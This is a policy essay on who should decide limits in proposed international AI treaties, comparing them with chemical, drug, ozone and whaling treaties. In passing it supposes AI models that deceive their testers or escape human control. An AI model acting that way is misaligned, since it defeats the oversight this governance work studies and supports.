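Exemptions from the limits come closer to the gatekeeper arrangement, because the council can grant them only for activities that the director-general considers safe. If waiting would pose a security risk, the director-general can immediately change the compute limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

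The agency can act most freely on individual training runs. If monitoring of a reported run reveals worrying abilities, the agency can order a pause until it considers the run safe. Article IV mentions no council vote on such an order, so the staff who monitor the run would probably decide.

### The coalition draft

The coalition draft has no standing conference. Its council starts with two members, the United States and China, and could admit others later. Both must agree to anything the council initiates, such as a budget, a challenge inspection or the choice of a director-general. They can invite other member states to join their debates, but not to vote.

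The Coalition Technical Body does much of the work that the secretariat does in the agency draft. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, the body may update most definitions and methods unless the council vetoes the change, while fundamental changes require an amendment that every council member supports. Either country can veto an update on its own.

Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement will be more flexible if few governments have to approve a change. That is plausible while the United States and China are on good terms, since only those two governments, rather than a council of 15, would have to approve a lower compute limit. But if they are in a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs, either could block technical changes to gain leverage, and the other member states could not outvote it.

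Emergency changes lapse more easily than ordinary ones in this draft. The director-general can make the same kinds of change as in the agency draft, again for 30 days. After that, the change needs approval from both countries, so either can end it by doing nothing, whereas an ordinary change survives if both do nothing. The draft also states no emergency exception to the general veto, which suggests that either country could cancel an emergency change on its first day.

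With so few decision-makers, the other countries must accept limits they did not set. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation, cites a UN advisory body's count of 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that belong to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. The coalition draft would ask such countries to join a treaty whose rules two governments can change without them. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers.

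### A director-general instead of a committee

Neither draft lists an independent scientific committee among its organs. Both give technical authority to permanent staff under a director-general. The council appoints the director-general for a four-year term, which it may renew once, and can dismiss them.

There are good reasons for this. To judge whether a training run is dangerous, someone has to study its code and data, which companies and governments will want to keep secret. Staff with security clearances can do that full-time, but outside professors who meet a few times a year can't. A single head can also act the same day, and governments know who is responsible if the decision turns out badly.

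The disadvantage is that the director-general answers to too few people on scientific questions. The director-general's staff monitor training runs, test models and propose new limits. The director-general also judges which activities are safe enough for an exemption, and can create or disband technical divisions, including the one for technical reviews. No separate body is responsible for pointing out the director-general's scientific mistakes. A director-general who hopes for a second term will also hesitate to offend the states that grant it.

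Secrecy adds to the problem in the coalition draft. MIRI explains that the Technical Body may share summaries of its tests on new models, but the details stay secret unless the director-general thinks publishing them is necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. An advisory committee that governments ignore can at least publish its warning, but if one of the two powers vetoed a lower limit under the coalition draft, outside scientists might never learn how strong the evidence for it was.

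The drafts have one group that makes technical judgments together, the Research Controls division, but its members represent governments. The division decides whether research should be controlled or banned, and these decisions are among the hardest scientific judgments in either treaty. Article VIII of the agency draft does not require the representatives to be scientists and gives no voting rule. In the OPCW, by comparison, secretariat staff may not take instructions from any government.

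Negotiators could fix much of this by adding a small committee that the director-general does not control. The committee would see the same evidence and have to publish its opinion of each proposed change. In an emergency, it could report during the 30 days when the change is already in force, so its review would cause no delay.

### Proposals that give scientists a separate role

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, separate the scientists from both the politicians and the inspectors. Their safety protocol would create a council for political decisions, a scientific commission and an agency, along with a joint laboratory and an adjudicator for legal disputes. The council would set the boundaries between four levels of risk:

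- AI with a negligible risk to global safety would need no common rules.
- Companies could develop AI with a manageable risk under license.
- Only the joint laboratory could develop AI with a higher but tolerable risk.
- Nobody could develop AI with an unacceptable risk until better safety measures had reduced it.

The commission would assess how risky each type of AI is and keep its assessments up to date. The agency would write the licensing standards and monitor compliance.

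Cass-Beggs and colleagues want scientists to judge how risky a system is, but the scientific commission's listed functions are only to assess, advise and recommend. The paper does not specify whose view would prevail if the commission rated a model unacceptable and the council preferred to call it tolerable. It also sets no voting rule for the council. The rule for the joint laboratory is clearer, since it could develop models beyond the licensing limit only if the agency recommended this and the council authorized it. That recommendation would come from the agency that writes and enforces the standards, not from the scientific commission.

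Scholefield and colleagues would give experts much more power in their Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The AI safety institutes would order pauses, set and revise the compute threshold, and choose how to calculate it. Member states would have to enforce the pauses, and the proposal gives them no way to overrule the institutes.

Governments would still have a lot of influence because the institutes are government bodies. Some tests require security clearances and deep access to a model, and Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run these only on models from its own country. In that case, the American institute would judge American models, and foreign institutes would have to trust its conclusions. The proposal has no voting rule for disagreements among the institutes. It also depends on China, which had no official national institute when the paper appeared in 2025,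 although five Chinese organizations together did similar work.

Other plans rely more on fixed compute thresholds. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, as Scholefield and colleagues summarize it, would reserve models above 10²³ FLOP for a joint laboratory and prohibit all development above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nobody would have to judge whether a particular model was too dangerous for a company to train, because the decision would depend only on the amount of compute. Whoever could change the thresholds would hold the real power. Miotti's treaty gives this power to a future agency, but it also has member states review the upper limit every year and leaves the agency's structure to later negotiations. It does not specify whose view prevails if the agency and the member states disagree.

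*A Narrow Path*, the ControlAI plan, has three phases. Countries would first act on their own to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, then build international institutions that could survive rivalry between states, and finally develop a mature science of measuring intelligence. The institutions would therefore begin work before anyone had the measurements that would make expert judgments reliable, which is a reason for governments to be careful about making those judgments final. The plan's executive summary gives no voting rules.

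In July 2026, Stauffacher proposed giving the UN's existing scientific panel on AI a role in a binding treaty. The treaty would cover only loss of control over AI and its misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. Its threshold would combine a compute level between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP with evidence of abilities well beyond those of earlier models, and the panel would review this threshold on a fixed schedule. Stauffacher's precedent is bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators considered both size and less measurable qualities, such as how hard a bank would be to replace, to identify the banks that could endanger the whole system. The panel would need similar judgment, because no formula shows when an ability is well beyond what came before. The proposal leaves open whether reviewing the threshold means recommending a new one or setting it.

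| Proposal and decision | Who proposes | Who decides | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency draft, ordinary change to a limit | Director-general | Council, by majority if consensus fails | Eight of 15 council members, if all vote |
| Agency draft, emergency change | Director-general | Director-general for 30 days, then the council | Eight of 15 council members, after 30 days |
| Coalition draft, ordinary change to a limit | Director-general | Coalition Technical Body | The United States or China |
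| Coalition draft, emergency change | Director-general | Director-general for 30 days, then both countries | The United States or China |
| Framework Convention, boundaries between risk levels | Scientific commission can advise | Council | Not specified |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, pausing a model | Safety institutes | Safety institutes | Nobody |
| Miotti's treaty, change to a threshold | Not specified | Future agency, with yearly review by states | Not specified |
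| Stauffacher's proposal, change to the threshold | UN scientific panel reviews it | Not specified | Not specified |

### Can science determine how much risk is acceptable?

The main argument against letting scientists make final decisions is that they can estimate a risk, but their evidence can't determine how much risk is acceptable. Suppose experts agree that a new model would save 2,000 lives a year through better medicines, but would also have a 1-in-5,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people. The expected loss is 200 lives a year, so on average the model would save far more people than it kills. A government could still reasonably refuse it. The people at risk may not be the ones who get the medicines, and many people think a sudden catastrophe is worse than the same number of deaths spread over centuries. More research would not settle whether to allow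 the model, because the experts already agree on its risks and benefits.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues want a globally representative process to decide on risks that all of humanity bears. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty instead lets the institutes judge both how large a risk is and whether it is unacceptable. A government that lost a valuable model under that treaty could fairly question the testers' authority to weigh the model's medical benefits.

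The argument is sound, but the line between assessment and policy is less clear than it looks. Even when scientists only assess, they make choices about acceptable risk, such as which harms to look for, how long to keep testing and whether a false alarm is worse than a missed danger. A committee that reports a danger at the first warning sign will stop some safe models, but waiting for firm proof will let some dangerous ones through. Governments that leave assessment to scientists therefore also leave them some policy decisions, often without noticing.

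The burden of proof is one of these choices, and it may decide most cases while the evidence is poor. Scholefield and colleagues contrast two views. Luca Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, so he recommends tests with results clear enough to justify a pause. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe. With today's tests, the first rule could allow a model that the second would stop, even if every expert read the results the same way. Member states should therefore set the burden of proof in the treaty instead of leaving the choice to the committee.

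### Setting the acceptable level in advance

Supporters of expert decisions can reasonably reply that states can choose the acceptable level of risk in advance and let experts apply it, much as a government can set an inflation target and leave interest rates to the central bank. Nuclear safety partly works this way. Cass-Beggs and colleagues note that the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core must typically be below one in 10,000 per year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the same figure as a goal. A reactor that only just met it would have about a 1-in-250 chance of such an accident over 40 years. Engineers can check a design against this number without having to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

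Setting the level in advance also makes it harder to play favorites, because governments would agree on it before they knew whose model would fail. Stauffacher similarly argues that rules based on what a system can do might be acceptable to rivals because they would apply equally to American, Chinese and European models.

States would have to specify whether the number applies to each advanced AI model or to all of them together. If they applied the nuclear figure to each model and 50 were in use, the chance of a disaster somewhere would be about 1 in 200 each year and nearly 1 in 10 over 20 years, assuming that the risks were independent. If the figure covered all 50 models together, each could have a risk of about 1 in 500,000 a year. States would also have to define what counts as a disaster. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania severely damaged a reactor core but released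 little radiation. A tolerable rate for core damage may therefore be far too high for an event that could kill millions.

Measuring the risk is a bigger problem. Nuclear engineers can combine the known failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies with decades of operating records, but there is no comparable data for AI. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers do not yet know how to design valid, reliable and comprehensive tests, and that rewording a prompt can significantly change the result. Experts also disagree widely about the risk. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

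Suppose the risk estimates for one model range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 per year, and the treaty's limit is 1 in 10,000. The model would be within the limit on the lowest estimate but over it on the highest. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest basing decisions on the most cautious estimates within a reasonable range, which would also give developers a motive to improve the science. States could put this rule in the treaty, but somebody would still have to decide which estimates are reasonable, and excluding the most worried expert could reverse the decision. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be technically possible to get this kind of assurance for an unprecedented technology.

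A treaty could avoid some of these difficulties by specifying a test result instead of a probability. Righetti's hypothetical example is a randomized trial of whether a model could help non-experts create a biological weapon. A safe version might give volunteers a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills and let half use the model. States could agree beforehand to stop any model that doubled the success rate, and scientists would design the trial and count the successes. Governments would choose the acceptable level, and outsiders could check whether the scientists had applied it correctly.

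This approach suits misuse better than loss of control, because no one can safely test whether a superintelligence would escape human control. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including regulators and any international standards body, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If they are right, no committee could honestly certify that a superintelligence met even a lenient limit. They propose prohibiting superintelligence outright, so states would make the main decision about acceptable risk when they sign the treaty.

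Even under a ban, someone must make a smaller decision of the same kind about how large a margin of safety the compute limit should have. Under both MIRI drafts, the director-general would propose changes to the limit, but neither draft states an acceptable level of risk to guide the choice.

### When expert decisions should be binding

Governments have a conflict of interest when they vote on limits for their own companies, which is a strong argument for delegating the decision to experts. A state may want a strict cap in general but oppose it when the cap would stop a leading national company. Delegation protects the treaty from such reversals and makes the rules more predictable for rivals.

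Opponents reply that states consent to the treaty they sign, not to whatever a committee later decides. This objection is weaker if the states have agreed to the procedure and set limits on it. For example, a treaty could let the committee move the cap anywhere between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP but require an amendment for anything outside that range. Each government would then know the strictest limit it might face. The objection is much stronger if the committee can redefine restricted research, because a government can't predict which fields the experts might add.

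A scientific committee can be accountable without elections. It can publish its evidence and reasoning, and governments can replace its members when their terms end. A clear standard also lets other scientists identify wrong decisions. These safeguards work poorly when the evidence is secret, which is likely for the most dangerous models. Giving the committee binding power also makes appointments matter more, so governments may choose loyal members over good scientists.

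Binding decisions by experts are best suited to matters that are urgent, technical and easy to reverse, such as pausing a single training run. If the experts pause a run wrongly, a company loses time and money, but if they have to wait for a vote, the run may finish first. Allowing someone to build superintelligence is far less urgent, and a mistake could be permanent. For that decision, a treaty could require both the scientists and the member states to agree.

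## How scientific committees take part in existing bans

Several treaties already require scientists and governments to act together before banning something. Five of them deal with persistent pollutants, trade in hazardous chemicals, ozone-depleting gases, drugs and whaling. In all five, experts advise the member states, which then decide. The treaties differ in how many states must agree and in whether a state that loses the vote must comply.

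### The Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants

The Stockholm Convention covers persistent organic pollutants, toxic chemicals that break down slowly, build up in living things and travel far from where people release them. Governments adopted it in 2001 with an initial list of 12 chemicals and a procedure for adding more. A review committee of 31 experts does the scientific work. Governments nominate the experts and the conference of the parties appoints them.

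Article 8, as reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001), sets out the procedure:

1. A member state proposes a chemical, and the secretariat checks that the proposal contains the required information.
2. The committee screens the chemical for persistence, accumulation in living things, long-range transport and harm. Some of the criteria are numerical. For example, a half-life of more than two months in water counts as persistent.
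3. The committee writes a risk profile and decides whether the chemical is likely to do enough harm far from its source to justify global action.
4. The committee writes a risk management evaluation, which covers possible controls, their social and economic effects, and the alternatives to the chemical.
5. The committee recommends whether to list the chemical, and the conference makes the decision.

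The treaty settles part of the argument about the burden of proof in advance. Once the risk profile shows that significant harm is likely, "lack of full scientific certainty" cannot stop a proposal. The committee can delay a ban by setting a chemical aside at the screening or risk profile stage, but it cannot prevent one. If it sets the chemical aside twice, the state that proposed the chemical can appeal to the conference, which can order the review to continue.

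Both bodies try to reach consensus first. If they fail, two-thirds of the committee members voting can adopt a recommendation, and three-quarters of the states voting can adopt a listing. A listing takes effect a year after the formal notice, except in states that opt out during that year. A state can also declare when it joins that new listings will bind it only once it accepts each one. The first nine additions took effect in August 2010 for 151 of the treaty's roughly 170 member states.

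The committee's hardest early case was endosulfan, an insecticide that India produced and used widely. The European Community proposed it in 2007. The committee had to vote to pass it through screening in October 2008 and again to move it past the risk profile in October 2009. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *6th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC-6)* (2010) reports that in the last round, India asked the committee to stop work until it had dealt with India's objections to the procedure and the evidence. The UN's legal adviser replied that the committee had followed the treaty. Of the 29 members present, 17 then voted to put the decision to a vote, two voted against doing so, and the rest abstained. The committee recommended a ban with exemptions by 24 votes to none, with five abstentions.

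The conference listed endosulfan in April 2011. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 25–29 April 2011* (2011), China warned that more voting could damage the committee's credibility. India accepted the listing, noting that users would have about six years to phase out the insecticide and could get a five-year extension. The ban took effect after the convention's usual one-year delay, about five years after the proposal. The committee's votes allowed the proposal to advance, but the exemptions and the long phase-out probably did more to persuade India.

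Four years later, concessions were not enough to win over India, which rejected the committee's findings on pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, and blocked consensus at the 2015 conference. Switzerland called for a vote, the first on a listing in the convention's history (Council of the European Union, 2015). The campaign group Pesticide Action Network counted 94 states in favor, two against and eight abstaining, while EnviroNews Nigeria's *Triple Cops* put the number in favor at 90. Abstentions don't count under the treaty, so with either figure about 98% of the votes supported the ban. However, the vote didn't bind India, because it had made the declaration that lets a state accept each listing separately.

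### Exemptions that the committee did not recommend

The conference prides itself on never having overturned a recommendation from its committee, but it can weaken a ban by adding exemptions, as it did in 2025 with chlorpyrifos, another insecticide. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024), the committee had recommended exemptions for some pests on specific crops, for ticks on cattle and for protecting wood in building foundations. At the conference, governments requested many more, citing food security and a lack of alternatives proven to work in their own countries. Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention* reported that the final list was much longer than the committee's. An observer asked why industry would bother with the committee if it could get exemptions at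 the conference without scientific scrutiny.

The same conference reopened an existing ban for the first time. Member states had agreed in 2023 to eliminate UV-328, an ultraviolet filter used in plastics. The committee's science was sound, but during its review it had relied on the airline industry's assurances that it was already switching to other sealants and adhesives. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025) reports that these assurances were wrong, and that the substance turned up in nearly 4,000 aircraft bound for more than 60 countries. Each plane contained only eight or nine grams. The conference allowed this use until the end of 2030 and urged states not to treat the decision as a precedent.

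### The Rotterdam Convention and chrysotile asbestos

The Rotterdam Convention is much less demanding and doesn't ban anything. Exporters of a listed chemical must follow each importing country's stated decision on whether to accept it. The convention is meant to give countries with few experts of their own the information to decide.

The procedure starts when a government that has banned or severely restricted a chemical notifies the treaty's secretariat. The Chemical Review Committee checks whether the notification meets the treaty's criteria, including whether the government evaluated the risk under its own country's conditions. Once notifications from two regions pass, the committee recommends listing the chemical and drafts a guidance document. The conference then decides by consensus and cannot resort to a vote if consensus fails. No member state can opt out of a listing.

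The committee found that chrysotile, or white asbestos, met the criteria for listing, and the conference agreed in October 2006, but chrysotile has still not been listed. Most states at the conference wanted to list it. Canada, Ukraine, Russia, Kyrgyzstan, India, Iran and Peru objected, citing scientific doubts or the material's usefulness in products such as pipes and roofing. The trade was worth about $600 million a year at the time.

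Objections have repeatedly kept chrysotile asbestos off the Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances, though the objecting countries have changed. In 2011, they were Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam, according to Insurance Journal (2011). A handful of countries blocked the listing again in 2017, as reported in Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances*. Canada stopped opposing the listing and later banned asbestos at home, but other countries took its place. Kazan-Allen, in *UN Convention Defiled*, names Russia, Kazakhstan, Zimbabwe, India, Kyrgyzstan and Pakistan as the opponents in May 2023.

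At the latest conference, in May 2025, six of the treaty's 167 member states opposed the listing, and the question moved to the next conference's agenda. That conference will be in Panama City, tentatively from 19 to 30 April 2027 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025), more than 20 years after governments agreed that chrysotile met the criteria.

Supporters have tried to change the consensus rule. A 2017 proposal would have let three-quarters of the states list a chemical, but the trade union magazine Hazards reports that governments sympathetic to the asbestos industry blocked that too. In 2023, other states proposed a new annex for chemicals that had failed to win consensus. The annex would have applied only to countries that ratified it, but the proposal narrowly missed the three-quarters majority needed to amend the treaty. A consensus rule is hard to remove because the states that benefit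 from it can usually block the change.

The opponents have some arguments besides commercial interest. Argentina and others say that private certification bodies treat a listing as a ban, so their farmers lose access to markets. Observers doubted this, since certifiers had marked many of the pesticides as hazardous before any listing. Brazil complained that the committee relies on national bans that "clearly lack in quality." But the committee does reject weak cases. IISD's *CRC 21 Advances Work on Pesticides Amid Evolving HHPs Governance Landscape* reports that the committee reviewed 35 notifications on 18 pesticides and found that many fell short, often because the notifying government had not evaluated the risk under local conditions.

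The two treaties' decisions on chlorpyrifos can be compared unusually directly because their conferences met together in Geneva in 2025. On 4 May, the Stockholm conference agreed to eliminate it. On 8 May, the Rotterdam conference could not agree even to share information about it, because Russia objected. The voting rule cannot fully explain the difference, since the Stockholm conference decided without a vote. Its members could also ask for exemptions or opt out. The Rotterdam conference had none of these ways to proceed when a state disagreed.

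### The Montreal Protocol and ozone-depleting gases

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of gases that damage the ozone layer. Under Article 6, member states must review these limits at least every four years and consult panels of experts beforehand. Of the three current panels, one assesses the ozone layer, one studies the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and one examines whether users can do without each gas and at what cost. Many members of the third panel, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, come from industries that use the gases and know the substitutes well.

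Member states, not the panels, propose rules, and they must do so at least six months before a meeting. A proposal that tightens the timetable for a gas the treaty already covers counts as an adjustment. If consensus fails, two-thirds of the states voting can adopt an adjustment, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment then binds every member state, including any that voted against it, normally six months after formal notice. A state cannot opt out of an adjustment and stay in the treaty.

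Adjustments made the treaty much stricter within a few years. The original text required industrialized countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s. After new evidence of ozone loss, member states agreed in 1990 to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

The replacements for CFCs caused a harder dispute. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) damage the ozone layer, though less than CFCs do, and developing countries had invested heavily in them. In September 2007, member states brought the final phase-out forward by ten years, to 2020 for industrialized countries and 2030 for developing ones. Developing countries agreed after securing a promise of "stable and sufficient" funding to cover their costs. The new dates were binding on all member states by May 2008, eight months later.

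Adding a new class of gas takes much longer, because it requires an amendment that binds only the states that ratify it. In 2009, small island states proposed limits on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate but do not destroy ozone. Member states adopted the limits at Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, and the amendment took effect in 2019.

Member states of the Montreal Protocol have adopted every adjustment by consensus and have never used the voting rule. The rule may still have helped, since a state that expects to lose a vote has a reason to bargain. But the treaty had other advantages. A few companies made most of the gases, substitutes appeared quickly, and a special fund paid developing countries to switch. Without these, the same voting rule might have led states to leave the treaty.

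### The UN drug conventions

Two treaties, from 1961 and 1971, control narcotic and psychotropic drugs. A member state or the World Health Organization (WHO) starts the process by notifying the UN that a substance may need different controls. WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence then reviews the evidence on abuse, dependence, harm and medical use, and WHO sends a recommendation to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs. The commission has 53 member states, which the UN's Economic and Social Council elects.

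Under the 1961 treaty, the commission decides by a simple majority of the members voting. It can accept or reject WHO's recommendation but cannot replace it. The 1971 treaty requires the votes of 36 of the 53 members, and the commission may weigh economic, social and legal factors as well as WHO's findings. Decisions under the 1961 treaty bind all its member states, most of which have no seat on the commission. A state that disagrees can ask the Economic and Social Council to review a decision, but it cannot opt out.

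The system can work quickly when few governments have anything to lose. WHO's experts reviewed carfentanil, an extremely powerful opioid, in November 2017, and the commission put it under the strictest controls in March 2018. The commission can also impose provisional controls under the 1961 treaty while WHO is still studying a substance.

Cannabis was much more difficult. The 1961 treaty had placed it both in Schedule I, with other controlled narcotics, and in Schedule IV, a stricter category for especially harmful drugs with little medical value. WHO's experts reviewed the evidence in 2018. They recommended removing cannabis from Schedule IV because of its medical uses, but keeping it in Schedule I. The commission postponed its decision in March 2019 and again in March 2020.

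It finally voted on 2 December 2020 and accepted the change by 27 votes to 25, with one abstention. If one supporter had voted against it, it would have failed. The commission adopted none of WHO's other cannabis recommendations. One would have clarified that international control does not cover preparations that are mainly cannabidiol, a compound that does not cause a high, and contain no more than 0.2% THC, the compound that does. The commission rejected it by 43 votes to six, with four abstentions.

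These votes were about loosening a control, so they are weak evidence about how governments adopt bans. But they show that expert advice may carry little weight once a subject becomes political. All 53 governments had the same WHO review, yet they split almost evenly. Many of those opposed worried about the message a change would send to the public, which was outside WHO's medical remit.

WHO's advice can also help prevent a ban. In 2015, China asked the commission to control ketamine, an anesthetic that is also a recreational drug. WHO advised against it because hospitals in poor countries depend on ketamine for surgery and controls could cut off supplies. The commission postponed the decision and did not impose controls.

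### The International Whaling Commission's moratorium

The 1946 whaling treaty requires changes to its catch limits to be "based on scientific findings." Its Scientific Committee assesses whale populations and advises the commission, in which each member state has one vote. Changing a limit takes three-quarters of the votes cast. A state that objects within 90 days is exempt from the change, and its objection gives the other states extra time to object.

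For years, the International Whaling Commission allowed more whaling than its scientists recommended. In the early 1960s, experts called for deep cuts in Antarctic catches, but the whaling nations agreed only to smaller cuts while the stocks collapsed. By the early 1980s, many countries without whaling fleets had joined the commission. On 23 July 1982, it voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The vote was 25 to seven, with five abstentions, and the measure needed 24 votes to pass.

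The Scientific Committee had not recommended a moratorium on every stock. Some populations were badly depleted, but others, such as the Antarctic minke whales, were still large. Supporters of the ban argued that the estimates were too uncertain to set safe limits. Uncertainty is a scientific reason for caution, but it does not determine how cautious to be. Some supporters also thought that killing whales was wrong, regardless of the size of the stocks.

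Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union lodged objections. Peru later withdrew its objection, and Japan did the same under pressure from the United States. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993.

Governments had described the moratorium as temporary and promised a full assessment by 1990. The Scientific Committee developed a cautious method for calculating safe catches and unanimously recommended it. When the commission declined to adopt the method in 1993, the committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The commission accepted the method the next year but has never used it to set commercial catches, partly because members could not agree on inspections. A Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling failed in 2018 by 41 votes to 27, and Japan left the treaty the following year.

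The three-quarters rule makes the moratorium as hard to lift as it was to adopt. Whether this is a success depends on the ban's purpose. The ban has protected whales better than the earlier catch limits did, but whaling nations have concluded that meeting the scientific conditions would not end it, which gave Japan less reason to remain a member.

### Which designs turned findings into bans

| Treaty | Votes needed if consensus fails | Escape for a state that disagrees | Contested decision | Time taken |
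|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm Convention | Three-quarters of states voting | Opting out, or accepting each listing separately | Endosulfan ban, 2011 | About five years from proposal to effect |
| Rotterdam Convention | No vote allowed | Blocking the decision | Chrysotile listing | Still blocked 19 years after states agreed that it met the criteria |
| Montreal Protocol, adjustment | Two-thirds, with majorities of developing and other countries | None within the treaty | Faster HCFC phase-out, 2007 | Eight months from adoption to effect |
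| 1961 drug convention | Simple majority of commission members voting | None within the treaty | Cannabis reclassification, 2020 | Two years from expert review to vote |
| Whaling treaty | Three-quarters of states voting | Lodging an objection | Moratorium, 1982 | About three years from adoption to effect |

In the chemicals treaties, disagreement among scientists was seldom the main obstacle. The Rotterdam experts had approved listing chrysotile before the 2006 conference, and governments caused every later delay. One exception was short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals. The Stockholm committee reviewed them for ten years before recommending a ban, partly because its members disagreed about whether the risk was global.

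Scientific committees' findings most reliably became bans when member states could outvote a minority. The Stockholm Convention and the Montreal Protocol allow such votes. States rarely hold them, but the possibility of a vote may have encouraged them to agree. The Rotterdam Convention requires consensus to list a chemical, so a state with a valuable export could block a listing by withholding its agreement. This evidence is only suggestive, because the treaties also differ in what they require of states and in how much money is at stake.

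The Stockholm and whaling treaties let a large majority act partly because a defeated state can opt out of the decision. A pollution ban that covers most countries still reduces pollution, and the whaling moratorium still protects most whales although Norway catches a few hundred a year. But the states whose conduct a ban is meant to change have the most reason to opt out. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem for adjustments by limiting them to gases that every affected member had already agreed to control, and by paying poorer countries to comply.

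Experts had the most influence when governments could not act without them. Under the 1961 drug treaty, states cannot choose their own classification for a drug, and under the Stockholm Convention they need a finished risk profile of a chemical before they consider banning it. By contrast, the whaling commission could adopt a moratorium that its scientists had not recommended. None of these treaties gives scientists the final decision, so none is a precedent for the binding pauses in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

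### Where AI is different

The Stockholm committee meets once a year and usually needs at least one meeting for each of its three stages, so a chemical takes about three years to reach the conference even if nobody objects. This delay is tolerable for a pollutant that people have used for decades, since a late ban still prevents further releases. An AI model can go from planned training run to worldwide release in much less time, and once its weights are public, no later ban can recall every copy. An AI treaty would have to combine the stages or allow provisional controls while the experts finish their work, like those the drug commission can impose.

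The effect of delay also depends on whether an activity starts out legal. A new chemical remains legal until member states list it, so its producer benefits from delay. Under both MIRI drafts, training runs above the limit start out illegal, so delay keeps the ban in place, as it has with whaling. But unlike the whaling moratorium, a compute limit weakens as algorithms improve. If either the United States or China could veto a lower limit, as under the coalition draft, the limit could lose its effect without anyone voting to relax it.

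An AI committee would have to keep more secret than the Stockholm Convention's committee does. More than 120 people attended the 2010 meeting on endosulfan, including 56 government observers and more than 20 representatives of nongovernmental organizations. Under the convention, information on health and safety "shall not be regarded as confidential." An AI treaty could adopt that principle for general findings, such as whether a model deceives its testers. But the committee could hardly publish the prompts that led a model to help design a weapon, or the details of a more efficient training method. Outside scientists would then be less able to catch mistakes, and the UV-328 case shows that a committee can be misled about a product even when its process is open. AI developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, and they have more to lose from a ban than the airlines had.

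AI risks are also harder to measure than chemical ones. The chemical experts disagree about individual cases, but they can measure how long a substance lasts in water and how much of it collects in fish, and another laboratory can repeat the work. The treaty gives them numerical criteria for some of these properties. AI testers have no comparable measure of a model's tendency to escape control. A committee could apply a compute limit as firmly as a half-life limit, but it would have much less evidence for choosing the number. Governments that disliked the result could then claim scientific doubt, as the chrysotile exporters did, and they would have better grounds for it than the exporters had.

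The lack of ready substitutes may be the greatest difficulty for an AI ban. Supporters of the endosulfan ban could point to more than 80 alternatives that experts had assessed, and makers of refrigerators could switch to other gases. A smaller AI model can replace a larger one in many ordinary jobs, but it would not satisfy a government that wants the most capable system before its rivals have it. But nobody yet depends on superintelligence as farmers depended on chlorpyrifos, so a ban on building it would face fewer requests to protect existing uses than a compute limit set below today's leading models, which many businesses already rely on.

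Opt-outs would also be more dangerous under an AI treaty than under the whaling convention. If Norway catches whales, the other members' restraint still saves whales elsewhere. If one country opted out of a ban on superintelligence and built it, everyone else's compliance might be worthless. An AI treaty would therefore need something closer to the Montreal Protocol's rule, under which changes bind every member. States accepted that rule for a short list of gases, when they could expect substitutes and there was money for countries that needed help. A government considering an AI treaty would have to accept the rule knowing less about what later changes might require it to give up.

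## Appointing the committee and protecting its independence

The more weight a treaty gives to its scientific committee, the more governments and companies gain by influencing who sits on it. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the closest existing model for a global committee on AI. The panel can only advise, yet critics have objected to its members' nationalities and employers and to its funders.

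The UN General Assembly's resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), founded the panel with 40 members, who assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They write one summary report a year, and shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. The reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and the panel may not cover military AI. A committee serving a ban on superintelligence could hardly exclude military AI, since armies as well as companies could train a prohibited model.

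### Nominating and selecting members

Under the Stockholm Convention, governments nominate the experts, so every member state can take part in the selection, but a government can also nominate someone who will defend a national industry. Tony Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that during the negotiations over the UN panel, developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role in nominations, while wealthier countries opposed any channel for political influence. Oweke negotiated for the developing countries and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

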